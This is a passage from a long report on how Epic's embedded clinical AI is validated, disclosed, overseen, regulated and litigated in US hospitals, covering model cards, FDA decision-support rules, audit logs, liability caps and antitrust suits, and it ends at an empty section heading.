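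In 2024 Epic also released *seismometer*, a free, open-source package that measures how a model performs on a hospital's own patients. Anyone can read the code, so a calculation that flatters the model would be hard to hide there. The important choices come earlier, when someone decides what counts as sepsis, which patients to include, and whether to score each patient once or every 15 minutes. The vendor's defaults determine these choices unless the hospital changes them, which hospitals with their own data scientists can do.

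So far, outsiders have been able to check Epic's predictive models because hospitals hold the outcome data and some have researchers who want to publish. These checks depend on a fairly small number of academic hospitals. Michigan produced both single-hospital results in the sepsis review and took part in the study of the second version.

### The federal disclosure rule

A federal regulation known as HTI-1 has also required vendors to tell hospitals about their predictive tools. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records systems. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to provide 31 facts about it, known as "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for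 the tool, its intended use, known risks, training data and measured performance, and the developer's plans for monitoring and maintaining it. The rule also required developers to manage the tools' risks.

In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures, often called model cards, to a nutrition label. The comparison slightly overstates their openness, because anyone can read a nutrition label, while the rule gave access only to what Healthcare Dive described as a limited set of identified users.

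A model card might have helped with the first sepsis model. If hospitals had read that the model used antibiotics as an input and had learned to predict billing codes, they would have had good reason to be suspicious. But the card's performance figure would have come from Epic, so hospitals would still have needed to test the model locally.

In October 2026, ONC finalized its proposal to eliminate the model card requirement, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). It kept many of the other certification requirements it had proposed to remove. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the changes take effect 60 days after the rule's publication on 28 October and a few on 1 January 2027, so the model card requirement is still in force in early December 2026 but will end within weeks.

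ONC's stated reasons included a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The requirement had been in force for only about a year when ONC made the proposal, which is very little time to show that a label improves care. There seems to be no good evidence on how many hospitals read the cards or whether reading them changed what anyone bought. Most of the cards may have gone unread, which would have been easy to check before removing them.

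Epic can keep giving its customers the same information, and it has commercial reasons to, since hospitals would ask awkward questions if the documents disappeared. It already publishes technical briefs on its models, but readers need access through an institution. Patel and colleagues found the company's performance figures in these briefs. Once the rule lapses, Epic will decide what the briefs contain.

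### Permission to publish

A hospital that finds a problem also has to be free to tell others. Some records vendors' contracts once restricted what customers could disclose about the software. Under rules that ONC issued in 2020 to implement the 21st Century Cures Act, developers of certified records software generally may not stop customers from discussing its usability, its security or their experience of using it. Developers may still restrict some disclosures, including discussion of parts of the software that users don't see. So a hospital could publish that a sepsis model missed two thirds of cases, but the vendor might object if the hospital also published the model's weights.

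The October 2026 rule amends several conditions vendors must meet to stay certified, but this one isn't among those it lists. The protection applies to certified records software, so a start-up that sells only an AI tool may be free to write a stricter contract. In that respect, hospitals may find it safer to criticise Epic's models than a small company's.

The published record suggests that Epic's customers can criticise it, since many of the 22 studies in the review came from hospitals that depend on Epic, and several were unflattering. This evidence is limited, because a study that a hospital's lawyers stopped wouldn't appear in any review.

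Some researchers would rather have independent bodies evaluate health AI. In *JAMA* in 2024, Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test it, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, promoted a similar idea. These laboratories would be most useful to small hospitals that can't run their own tests. The laboratories would still need patient records from hospitals and the vendor's agreement to run a built-in model outside the vendor's software. A laboratory's certificate would also share the main weakness of Epic's own figures, which is that they come from other hospitals' patients.

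The 2026 test of the second sepsis model used a simpler arrangement, in which each of the four health systems ran the same analysis on its own patients and the researchers compared the results without any patient data leaving the hospitals. Smaller hospitals could join a study like that if a larger partner supplied the code and the statisticians. Epic would not have to run the study, but every participating hospital would still need Epic's software to produce the scores.

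## Who can watch, change or stop the AI once it is running?

A sepsis model that passed its test in March can fail in September because the patients, the model or the software around it has changed. Someone then has to notice the failure, find the cause, and correct the model or turn it off. This oversight depends on who sees the logs of what the AI did, who is told about updates, who can turn the model off, and who pays if a patient is harmed.

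### The hospital's committee

Hospitals are closest to the patients, and most of those with predictive AI have made someone responsible for evaluating it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief based on the AHA survey, reports that in 2024 these hospitals most often held a dedicated AI committee or task force accountable (66%), followed by department heads (60%). About 74% named more than one body, and a quarter named four.

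Chang and colleagues compare hospitals' shared responsibility for evaluating AI models to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same models. But each group in a bank has its own job, and the survey doesn't show whether the hospital bodies do. In a separate survey that HIT Consultant reports, a third of hospital leaders named unclear ownership as a barrier to passing an AI audit. Accountability for evaluating a model also doesn't include the power to switch it off. IT staff, who would usually have to do that, came last among the named groups at 41%.

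AI governance committees may have become more common since the AHA's survey. CPI's *Beyond the Algorithm*, an article by a health care lawyer and an investment adviser, cites a December 2025 survey in which 84% of health care organisations had one. The two surveys had different respondents, so the rise from 66% may not be real.

Many of these committees have few records to work from. In the survey HIT Consultant reports, only 29% of hospitals enforced policies that covered an inventory of their models, where each came from and who had approved it. Another 48% were still drafting them. Vendors cause some of the difficulty, since 41% of leaders complained that vendors supplied too few documents, such as model cards and reports on declining performance. But 37% said their own tracking of data inputs and model versions was incomplete, and hospitals can fix much of that themselves.

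The most prominent advice on overseeing AI tools in use is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, released in September 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). It advises hospitals to set up a formal governance structure, keep their boards informed, and check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than tools that handle paperwork. It also advises them to settle during contract negotiations who will monitor each tool, and to set up a channel for the vendor to report model updates, because an update may call for an unplanned check.

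The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance is sensible, but Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* points out that none of it is binding. It sets no deadline for telling a hospital about an update and has no rule on who may switch a tool off. It leaves such terms to contracts, and a hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs. A hospital that adds Epic's AI after running Epic for ten years already has a vendor it can't easily leave.

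### The vendor and the company behind the model

A hospital usually keeps the simplest control over a built-in tool, the choice of whether to use it. Memorial Health, for example, has left 50 Epic features off. The hospital can adjust the settings the vendor exposes, such as alert thresholds, but other changes to how the tool works are mostly up to the vendor.

Hospitals have some say over when updates to the records software arrive. *Epic Sapphire release to go live July 28* (2024) gives the timetable at Providence, a health system. Staff stopped changing their own configuration on 23 June, published training material on 8 July and installed the release on 28 July. Preparation doesn't catch every fault. Houston Methodist's *Aug. 14 Epic Update Known Issues* lists faults that the Texas health system found after going live, including patients' copayments disappearing from a registration screen.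 The hospital had to work with the vendor to resolve them.

Generative tools can depend on a company other than the records vendor. Epic works with Microsoft on its AI, and Rock Health's *Epic goes APE (Art, Penny, and Emmie)* describes an expansion of that partnership in August 2025. When a built-in tool sends its requests to a model that another company hosts, the tool's behaviour can change when that company replaces the model, regardless of when the hospital schedules its own update. The hospital's contract is with the records vendor, so it will probably learn of the change only if the vendor tells it. The model maker may know that a new version behaves differently without knowing which hospital workflows depend on the old behaviour.

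### Where the FDA's oversight stops

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device before it is sold and keeps some control over it afterwards. According to CPI, since December 2024 makers have been able to submit a plan for expected changes to their AI and, once the FDA approves the plan, make those changes without applying again each time.

Much of the AI in a hospital's records system falls outside these rules. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The FDA explains how it reads the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and the training provider CITI Program describe in roughly these terms:

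- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns from signal-recording equipment.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's data or trusted clinical references.
- It supports a health professional's decision without driving it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

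These conditions can be hard to apply to a sepsis model. The model warns staff and leaves treatment to them, which supports excluding it from device regulation. But a nurse on a night shift may have no practical way to review the basis for a risk score. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* also lists time-critical use among the features that can bring even lower-risk software under FDA regulation, and staff must act on a sepsis warning quickly for it to help. A readmission score has a stronger case for exclusion because staff can consider it before discharge. Tools for patients generally count as devices, which could matter for an assistant like Emmie if it moved from explaining results to recommending treatment.

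The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software dates from January 2026 and replaced a 2022 version. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it added conditions that weren't in the statute. The FDA revised the guidance without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented the new guidance as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the document doesn't mention AI specifically. Chen (2026), in *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software*, reports that the agency replaced the 6 January text with a revised version on 29 January.

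According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that meets the conditions for exclusion doesn't have to follow the FDA's device rules before or after it goes on sale. If an update makes an excluded readmission score worse, those rules don't require the vendor to have the update reviewed or to report the failure. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest that hospitals voluntarily and anonymously report such incidents to an independent organisation, which could look for patterns across hospitals. This could work well, but only for failures that hospitals notice and choose to report.

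The period after launch matters. CPI cites a study of the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by November 2024, in which about 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for excluded software, because it has no recall system.

Extending the FDA's rules to more hospital AI might protect patients but also strengthen Epic's position among records vendors. CPI estimates that a health start-up should expect to spend $75,000 to $250,000 on basic regulatory and security work, and more than $500,000 if it needs FDA clearance. Epic could easily afford that, but many of its smaller rivals could not.

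### The gap in the audit trail

The audit trail, or audit log, is a basic tool of oversight, and the records vendor designs it. The trail matters more with AI agents because it can show what an agent read and changed.

In September 2026 Judy Faulkner, Epic's founder and chief executive, told a conference that Epic had used an AI model to look for security flaws in its own software and had found some that could let an intruder reach patient data undetected. The model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026) reports that Epic paused some product development to install fixes. According to PYMNTS's *Epic's AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access* (2026), the flaws affected certain configurations of MyChart, the patient portal, and could keep access out of the audit logs. Epic moved engineers off new features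 for about six weeks. Epic's security chief had publicly confirmed in August that the company was taking part in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, as Fierce Healthcare's *More tidbits from Epic UGM* reports.

Epic deserves credit for looking for the flaws and disclosing them. But a hospital committee that read its audit log every morning, however carefully, would have seen nothing wrong. Nor could it use the log afterwards to find out whether anyone had exploited the flaws, because the relevant entries would be missing.

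A third-party tool gives the hospital a partial safeguard. The developer's servers usually keep a separate record of the data the tool received, and the hospital can compare that record with the vendor's log. With a built-in tool, both records may come from the same company.

### One faulty update in many hospitals

When many hospitals use the same tool, they can all get the same fault at once, which is called correlated failure. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a sepsis model, and each model has a 1% chance per year of breaking in an update.

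If 100 hospitals each use a different model and the faults are independent, one hospital a year gets a broken model on average. The chance that ten or more do in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 use the same model, the average is still one hospital a year, but nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year the model breaks at every hospital. That year is worse than 100 separate failures spread over a century, because patients can't go to a neighbouring hospital with a working model, and no hospital has a different tool whose results would make staff suspicious.

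Rahul Gomes, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire, told Hook that an attacker who got into one common platform "can bring everything down", whereas separate systems would take longer to attack. He also said that a company of Epic's size can afford the best AI models to find weaknesses in its software, which benefits every hospital that uses it.

Central control also makes correction faster, sometimes much faster. Suppose each hospital with a broken model has a 5% chance per day of noticing, and the supplier then takes a week to fix it. A hospital with its own model would take 20 days on average to notice, so its model would stay broken for about 27 days. If 100 hospitals share the same broken model, the chance that at least one notices on the first day is over 99%. If the supplier then fixes it everywhere within a week, each hospital has a broken model for only about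 8 days.

This advantage depends on hospitals reporting faults and on the vendor telling the others. Epic makes a similar promise for security concerns. According to *Reporting Potential Security Vulnerability*, it investigates customers' reports and gives its other customers guidance "as necessary". Customers can also limit the damage by installing updates on different dates, so that a fault shows up at a few hospitals before it reaches the rest.

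The calculation also assumes that hospitals notice faults independently. If all 100 watch the model through the same vendor dashboard that can't show the fault, they will all miss it. If they then take 20 days to find it and the vendor takes a week to fix it, the shared model also averages 27 hospital-days a year, and its advantage disappears. Faults that only make a model less accurate are even harder to spot. A vendor can produce one correction quickly, but each hospital has to adopt it, and many kept Epic's first sepsis model for years after a better one came out.

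### Who answers for harm

The law on who pays when AI contributes to an injury is unsettled. According to CPI, ordinary malpractice law still holds clinicians responsible even when they relied on an AI recommendation in good faith. Patients can sue a developer for poor design or failure to warn, but manufacturers are often protected by the learned-intermediary doctrine, under which their duty is to warn the doctor, who then decides what is right for the patient. A vendor that meets the FDA's fourth condition for staying outside the device rules, by letting clinicians review each recommendation, can also argue that the clinician made the decision.

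Contracts can shift more of the cost to hospitals, as Epic's published API agreement does. Suppose a hospital pays $50,000 a year in API fees and loses a $1 million lawsuit, partly because an Epic interface delivered the wrong laboratory result to a third-party model. For a customer that pays this much, the agreement caps Epic's liability at one year's fees, so the hospital could recover no more than $50,000 from Epic. If the patient also sued Epic, the hospital would have to defend Epic.

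Vendors have a reasonable case for clauses that limit their liability. Epic doesn't choose an outside model's alert threshold and can't see whether a doctor ignored a warning. If Epic had unlimited liability for every connected tool, it would also raise its prices or allow fewer connections. But the clauses make hospitals pay for faults that only the vendor could have prevented, which gives the vendor less financial reason to prevent them. Large health systems may be able to negotiate better terms, but small hospitals usually can't.

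Terms for built-in AI are harder to compare, because hospitals seldom publish their main contracts with records vendors. If Epic accepts more responsibility for its own models than for outside ones, hospitals have a legitimate reason to prefer Epic's. Otherwise, a hospital that chooses the built-in tool because it expects one company to take responsibility for it may be mistaken about what that company has promised.

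A hospital that goes to court has to show what the AI did. CPI notes that when a model changes over time, investigators need to know which version was running and what data had shaped it. Balonis (2026) argues in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question* that the American Medical Association's AI framework shifts liability towards health systems, so they need logs tying each use of patient data to a particular person or tool. Balonis is the security chief of Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but it holds up regardless. If the AI tool is built into the records system, much of the evidence would come from the records vendor's software, and the vendor may be the company the hospital is trying to blame.

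## What are courts and competition authorities being asked to decide?

In the competition cases against Epic, courts are being asked to decide whether the company has illegally used its control of records to shut out other firms. Two health data companies and the state of Texas have brought these suits, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition authorities, is reportedly investigating. No court in these cases has yet ruled that Epic broke competition law.

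### What a plaintiff has to prove

The main federal competition statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 bans monopolising a market or trying to. Having a monopoly is legal, so a plaintiff has to show that the firm won or kept its monopoly by some means other than a better product, good management or luck.

Courts often infer monopoly power, the power to control prices or exclude competitors, from a firm's market share. In a 1945 ruling against the aluminium maker Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough, 60 or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was not enough. Judges still use these numbers as a rough guide. Epic's shares, 43.7% of hospitals and 56.9% of beds, are below the range Hand called doubtful, so a plaintiff has a stronger case if it defines a narrower market in which Epic has hardly any competition.

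The cases draw on several overlapping theories. Refusal to deal and essential facilities are usually ways of proving the anticompetitive conduct in a monopolisation claim.

| Theory | Accusation | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Monopolisation | The firm got or kept a monopoly by shutting out rivals | Monopoly power in a defined market, and exclusionary conduct |
| Attempted monopolisation | The firm is trying to get a monopoly this way | Exclusionary conduct, intent to monopolise, and a dangerous probability of success |
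| Leveraging | The firm used a monopoly in one market to take over another | Much the same as attempted monopolisation, in the second market |
| Tying | Customers can have one product only if they also take another | Two separate products, a real condition linking them, power over the first, and a substantial effect on sales of the second |
| Refusal to deal | The firm won't supply or cooperate with a rival | Monopoly power, and usually that the firm ended a profitable arrangement for no sensible reason except to hurt the rival |
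| Essential facilities | The firm denies rivals something they can't compete without | A monopolist controls it, rivals can't reasonably duplicate it, and sharing it is feasible |

Epic's cheap bundle of AI tools probably isn't tying if a hospital can buy the records system without the AI, although it resembles tying. A low price for the bundle could still be illegal under other rules, which generally require some proof that the seller priced below cost.

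US courts rarely order a firm to deal with its rivals. The Supreme Court gave three reasons in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Firms may invest less if they have to share what they build, judges are badly placed to set prices and terms, and forcing competitors to negotiate may help them collude. If a court ordered Epic to give a sepsis start-up write-back access, it would have to decide which functions to include, at what price and how quickly, and perhaps revisit those decisions after each software release.

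The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which the owner of three ski mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth and refused to sell it lift tickets even at the retail price. In *Trinko* the Court put that case near the outer limit of liability. It also said that it had never endorsed the essential-facilities theory, and that the theory does not apply where a government agency can compel sharing. Epic could therefore cite the ban on information blocking as a reason for a court not to intervene.

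### Particle Health

Particle Health, a New York start-up, sells software that retrieves patients' records from many systems. It sued Epic in September 2024 over "payer platforms", which let health insurers retrieve records in bulk, then store and analyse them. Epic launched one in 2021. In 2023, Particle began selling to insurers that also provide care.

Particle requests records through Carequality, an organisation whose rules let separate networks exchange them. According to *The Interoperability Wars* (2026), a presentation by the law firm Clark Hill, networks widely accept requests made to treat a patient, while requests for payment or analytics face more restrictions. A company that wants records for another reason therefore has an incentive to label its requests as treatment.

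In March 2024 Epic filed a dispute with Carequality, saying that some Particle customers had done this. Most of what follows is Particle's account, as the judge summarised it in Buchwald (2025), *Particle Health Inc. v. Epic Systems Corp*. Particle alleges that Epic stopped answering requests from 34 Particle customers, about a fifth of the total, although the dispute concerned only three. It also alleges that Epic told one of the 34, the analytics company XCures, that it could regain access only if it left Particle. XCures moved to another supplier and regained access. New Particle customers, who used to get approval within two days, allegedly often waited more than a month.

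In its October 2024 decision, Carequality found that two of the three disputed customers had wrongly claimed to be treating patients, and suspended them for 12 months. The third could continue after giving some assurances. Carequality found that Particle had not hidden who was asking for records, but put it under six months of extra supervision. Carequality also found that Epic lacked clear criteria for judging whether a customer was providing treatment, though it didn't think Epic was treating Particle differently from other networks.

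The XCures allegation is probably the most damaging to Epic. If Epic was worried about what XCures did with the records, switching suppliers wouldn't have fixed the problem. Epic could answer that it distrusted Particle's vetting, and the two suspensions give that answer some support.

In September 2025 Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald dismissed five of Particle's nine claims, including defamation and the Section 1 claim, which failed because Particle hadn't plausibly alleged that Epic had an agreement with anyone. She allowed the claims of monopolisation, attempted monopolisation, leveraging and interference with a contract to proceed. According to MLex's *Epic Systems fails to get Particle's US antitrust claims dismissed* (2025), she found that the alleged conduct supported an inference that Epic had acted uneconomically. That finding matters under the rule on refusals to deal. Particle can also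 point to an arrangement that Epic ended, because Epic used to answer these customers' requests.

At this stage a judge has to assume the facts the plaintiff alleges are true, so the ruling isn't evidence that Epic did any of this. According to PYMNTS, Epic stressed that the court had dismissed most of the claims and said it was confident the rest would fail.

Particle also has to prove that payer platforms are a separate market. A standard test is whether a company that controlled every payer platform could profitably raise its price by a small amount, usually about 5%. If the company charged $1.00 per record and each record cost it $0.60, raising the price to $1.05 would increase its profit per record from $0.40 to $0.45. The increase would be profitable unless the company lost more than about 11% of its sales. Particle says few insurers would leave, because the alternatives are fax and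 manual services that cost much more per record. It alleges that Epic has more than 90% of the payer platform market.

Buchwald accepted this as plausible but had doubts. She called it "frustrating" that the two companies disagreed on whether Epic's platform retrieves records in bulk for treatment, and she was unsure that the products compete. Most of the 34 customers were not insurers, and neither was XCures, so much of the alleged harm fell outside the market Particle has to prove.

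She therefore suggested limited discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over evidence, on who counts as a payer, what the two products do and what alternatives exist. "Market definition is the whole ballgame (for now)," Keeler wrote, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*. Within two weeks the companies were arguing over the scope of that discovery, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic, Particle Health spar over scope of discovery in antitrust lawsuit*. The Sequoia Project, in *Particle Health Inc. v. Epic Systems Corporation*, gives the case's status as pending. (The Sequoia Project is a non-profit that promotes record exchange.)

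### CureIS Healthcare

CureIS Healthcare, which sells add-on software for managed care, sued Epic in a California federal court in May 2025. CureIS's products need data from its customers' records and insurance-administration systems. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic hit with lawsuit alleging anticompetitive practices*, CureIS alleges that Epic blocked data those products needed, pressed shared customers to switch to Epic's own tools, and tried to discourage customers from buying from CureIS by promoting products it had not yet developed.

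Epic generally responds to accusations like these by denying that it engages in anticompetitive behaviour. There seems to be no reported ruling yet on whether CureIS's claims can proceed, and The Sequoia Project's *CureIS Healthcare, Inc. vs. Epic Systems Corporation* lists the case as pending.

Besides its monopoly claims, CureIS accuses Epic of false advertising, unfair competition and interfering with CureIS's contracts. It could win on those claims even if the court decided that Epic had plenty of competitors.

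### Texas

Texas filed the broadest case in December 2025. Attorney General Ken Paxton alleges that Epic limits hospitals' use of their own data, obstructs competing developers, and delays or denies record access to providers on other systems. A summary by the National Association of Attorneys General adds that Epic allegedly uses penalty fees to stop customers from switching to competing applications. Texas wants court orders to end the conduct and restore competition, along with damages and penalties.

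Texas also makes a claim that has little to do with competition, alleging that Epic's default settings illegally hide parts of children's records from their parents once a child turns 12. The Source on Healthcare Price and Competition's *State of Texas v. Epic Systems* suggests, based on the wording of Paxton's press release, that this claim may have been the main motive for the suit. That would be a reason to doubt Texas's commitment to the competition claims, but it has little bearing on whether they are true.

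Epic called the suit "flawed and misguided". It told Landi that doctors and health systems decide what parents can see, and that its customers exchange over 725 million records a month, more than half with systems that aren't Epic's. Over the previous year they had shared information with almost 1,000 patient apps two billion times. These figures are good evidence against any claim that Epic generally keeps records locked up. They don't disprove the narrower accusation, because a vendor could exchange that many records and still obstruct a handful of competitors.

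Texas sued only under state law, which Keeler thinks was meant to keep Epic from moving the case to federal court. Unlike private companies, the state could demand documents before suing. Keeler wrote in *Epic's Two-Front War* in December 2025 that Epic was trying to seal this evidence, and that its release could break the deadlock over discovery in the Particle and CureIS cases. The Texas case is pending, according to The Sequoia Project's *Texas v. Epic Systems Corporation*.

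Patients have also sued Epic, in a class action in a Texas federal court. The American Association for Disability Justice brings claims under antitrust law, disability law and the ban on information blocking. Epic asked the court to dismiss the case on 15 May 2026, according to The Sequoia Project's *American Association for Disability Justice (AADJ) v. Epic Systems Corporation*. The information-blocking claim looks weak because Congress left enforcement of that ban to federal agencies.

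### The FTC investigation

The FTC has sent other health technology companies demands for information about how Epic grants or withholds access to data, two unnamed sources told Godoy in August 2026. Epic denied behaving anticompetitively, and the FTC declined to comment. Investigations like this often take years, and many end without a case.

Still, the FTC can compare how Epic treats dozens of developers, while Particle, as a single plaintiff, sees mainly its own dealings. The FTC can also bring a case under the FTC Act, which prohibits everything the Sherman Act does and, at least in principle, somewhat more.

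### Suits over noncompete terms

A company building software for Epic's customers needs people who know Epic's systems, many of whom used to work at Epic. Epic's employment terms restrict them from joining competitors for a time, and they can lose stock if they do. Texas challenges Epic's restraints on employees in its complaint.

Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, challenged Epic's noncompete terms in a Wisconsin court in January 2026. Epic keeps a list of companies it counts as competitors, and Veeva said that a job candidate withdrew two days after Epic added Veeva to the list, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic faces appeal in noncompete lawsuit*. The judge dismissed the case on 29 April, ruling that a would-be employer that isn't bound by the contract has no standing to challenge it. He didn't decide whether the terms were lawful. Veeva has appealed.

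Ms Hull, a former Epic employee, avoids that obstacle in her suit because she is bound by the terms herself. Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Epic employee sues over noncompete* reports that she also objects to clauses in Epic's customer contracts that allegedly stop customers from hiring its former staff. She says the medical products company Abbott took her off Epic-related trips and meetings after hearing that former Epic employees shouldn't do such work for 12 months. She is seeking a court order covering herself and other former employees in California, but not damages.

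These cases may matter more to AI start-ups than their size suggests, because access to Epic's interfaces is worth less to a company that can't hire anyone who knows how to use them. But nobody seems to have measured how many engineers the terms keep away from Epic's competitors.

### Epic's privacy defence and its own lawsuit

Epic argues that hospitals control access to their records, that its systems exchange data widely, and that some companies it has restricted took records under false pretences. The last argument matters most in court because a firm accused of excluding a rival can answer that it had a legitimate reason.

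On 13 January 2026, Epic sued Health Gorilla, a network that connects companies to health records, and several companies that had allegedly used it. Its co-plaintiffs were the health systems Reid Health, Trinity Health and UMass Memorial Health, and OCHIN, a non-profit health technology organisation. Epic (2026) says that nearly 300,000 records of its customers' patients were improperly taken.

One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, has largely conceded. It admitted in March that it had given patient records to law firms, and in April the court permanently barred it from the two main national exchange frameworks and required it to delete the records, according to Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms*. The admission makes it hard to dismiss Epic's concern as a pretext, particularly since Epic had accused a Particle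 customer of something similar in 2024.

Epic also accused SelfRx, a company that manages chronic conditions, of retrieving over 100,000 records, more than a third of the alleged total. Epic dropped those claims in June 2026, and SelfRx said it didn't know who had taken the records (Olsen, 2026, *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit*). If SelfRx is right, someone else took them, perhaps using its name, which would make the exchange networks look even less secure.

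Health Gorilla denies the allegations. Its chief executive called the suit an "irresponsible use of litigation as a weapon", TechTarget reports. In February the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the networks' own procedures should have settled the dispute. The GuardDog judgment did not affect the claims against Health Gorilla.

The abuse seems real, but a company can still use a real problem as a pretext for excluding a competitor. A court would look at whether Epic's restrictions fitted the problem, for instance whether it cut off only the suspect customers and applied the same checks to everyone.

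The argument that hospitals control access is harder to assess. Epic's policy sent new Particle customers for approval to a council of fifteen volunteers drawn from Epic's customers. If the council acted independently, hospitals had a say in who got access. But Buchwald, working from Particle's allegations, saw no sign that the council had economic interests separate from Epic's.

### What the cases could settle about AI

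None of these cases centres on an AI tool. But Clark Hill lists AI tools among the add-ons that vendors tie to their core records systems, so the same legal theories could easily extend to AI.

A win for Particle would show that a court can treat a product built on health records as a separate market, and can punish Epic for cutting off a competitor in that market. An AI company would still have to prove that its own product is a separate market. A scribe company would struggle, because Microsoft and Abridge led the scribe market at the end of 2025. A company that drafts replies to patients' portal messages might do better, since most hospitals that use AI for this rely only on their records vendor.

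The company would also have to show harmful conduct, and the rule on refusals to deal favours companies that already have access. If Epic withdrew an interface that Abridge had used for years, Abridge could argue much as Particle does. A start-up that never had write-back could not make that argument. The rule may also make Epic slower to open new interfaces, because closing them later would carry a legal risk.

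Epic's privacy defence would also be weaker against most hospital AI. Particle's customers requested records from institutions across the country, and those institutions couldn't easily check who was asking. A sepsis tool, by contrast, reads one hospital's records under a contract with that hospital. Epic would have to rely more on safety arguments, such as the risk that outside software enters a wrong order.

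CureIS is in a position closer to that of AI companies, because it sells add-on software that Epic allegedly deprived of data while promoting its own alternative. Its complaint about undeveloped products resembles Wachter's point that Epic's early AI announcements lead hospitals to delay purchases. But a ruling for CureIS wouldn't make early announcements illegal, since a company can normally announce a product it intends to release.

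AI companies may learn very little from an Epic win, because Judge Buchwald could rule that payer platforms aren't a separate market without deciding whether Epic treated Particle fairly.

Texas and the FTC could have a wider effect, because either could seek an order covering every outside developer. A Texas order would rest on state law, but Epic might find it simpler to change its practices nationwide. An FTC settlement could set terms for access without a trial, although it wouldn't create a precedent for other records vendors. The order or settlement would have to specify interfaces, prices and response times in enough detail for someone to check whether Epic was complying.

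## Do data-sharing rules weaken the leverage, and what stronger remedies are proposed?

Federal data-sharing rules already cover some of the access that Epic's opponents are seeking in court. They make it fairly easy for an AI tool to read a hospital's records, but they do much less about writing data back to those records, placement on the screen and price. In October 2026, ONC postponed changes that would have tightened the rules.

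### The ban on information blocking

Congress banned information blocking in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and ONC issued the detailed rules in 2020. The ban applies to health care providers, developers of certified records software, and networks that move records between organisations. A start-up that sells only an AI tool usually falls outside it. A developer or network breaks the law if it knew, or should have known, that a practice was likely to interfere with access to health information. A hospital breaks the law only if it knew the practice was unreasonable.

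The ban covers most of what a hospital records about identifiable patients and uses to make decisions about them. This is much broader than USCDI, the federal list of data that certified interfaces have to include, and it takes in the hourly urine output that a sepsis model needs. The ban doesn't cover records with the identifying details removed, so a rival developer can't use it to get access to Cosmos, Epic's pooled research database.

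The inspector general of HHS can fine a developer or network up to $1 million per violation, and began enforcing the ban in September 2023. Hospitals can instead lose part of their annual increase in Medicare payments. Wachter puts Epic's revenue at more than $5 billion a year, so one maximum fine would cost it less than two hours' revenue. If delaying a rival's write-back would bring a vendor $20 million in extra AI sales, and the vendor has a 5% chance of being fined, the delay is profitable on average unless the fine exceeds $400 million, which would take more than 400 violations. The strength of the deterrent therefore depends on whether officials count a blocking policy as one violation or as a separate violation for each hospital and request it affects.

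ONC has also written exceptions to the ban. The ones that matter most for AI are these:

| Exception | What it allows a vendor to do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Withhold data to comply with privacy law or respect a patient's wishes | The vendor must meet detailed conditions |
| Security | Block a connection that threatens the records | The measure must fit the specific risk and apply to everyone alike |
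| Preventing harm | Refuse data that it reasonably suspects are wrong or belong to another patient | The suspicion must concern specific data |
| Infeasibility | Refuse what it can't reasonably do | The vendor must give written reasons within ten business days |
| Manner | Supply the data by a different route from the one requested | Standard formats take priority |
| Fees | Charge for access, including a reasonable profit | Fees must reflect costs and can't depend on whether the customer competes with the vendor |
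| Licensing | Charge royalties for its technology | The vendor must start negotiating within ten business days and can't demand a promise not to compete |

A vendor that meets an exception is safe. One that doesn't may still be innocent, because officials judge each case on its facts. ONC also revises the exceptions from time to time. ASTP/ONC's *HTI-3 Final Rule* changed the privacy and infeasibility exceptions in December 2024, partly to address reproductive health care. (ASTP/ONC was ONC's name at the time.)

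The limits on fees may not protect AI start-ups, because they don't apply when a vendor supplies access in the way the developer asked for, on terms both have accepted. Where the limits do apply, a price of a dollar per API call would be hard to defend if the call cost Epic a fraction of a cent. But a start-up that is running out of money may well accept a bad price because it can't wait for a federal investigation.

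### Write-back and the HTI-5 rule

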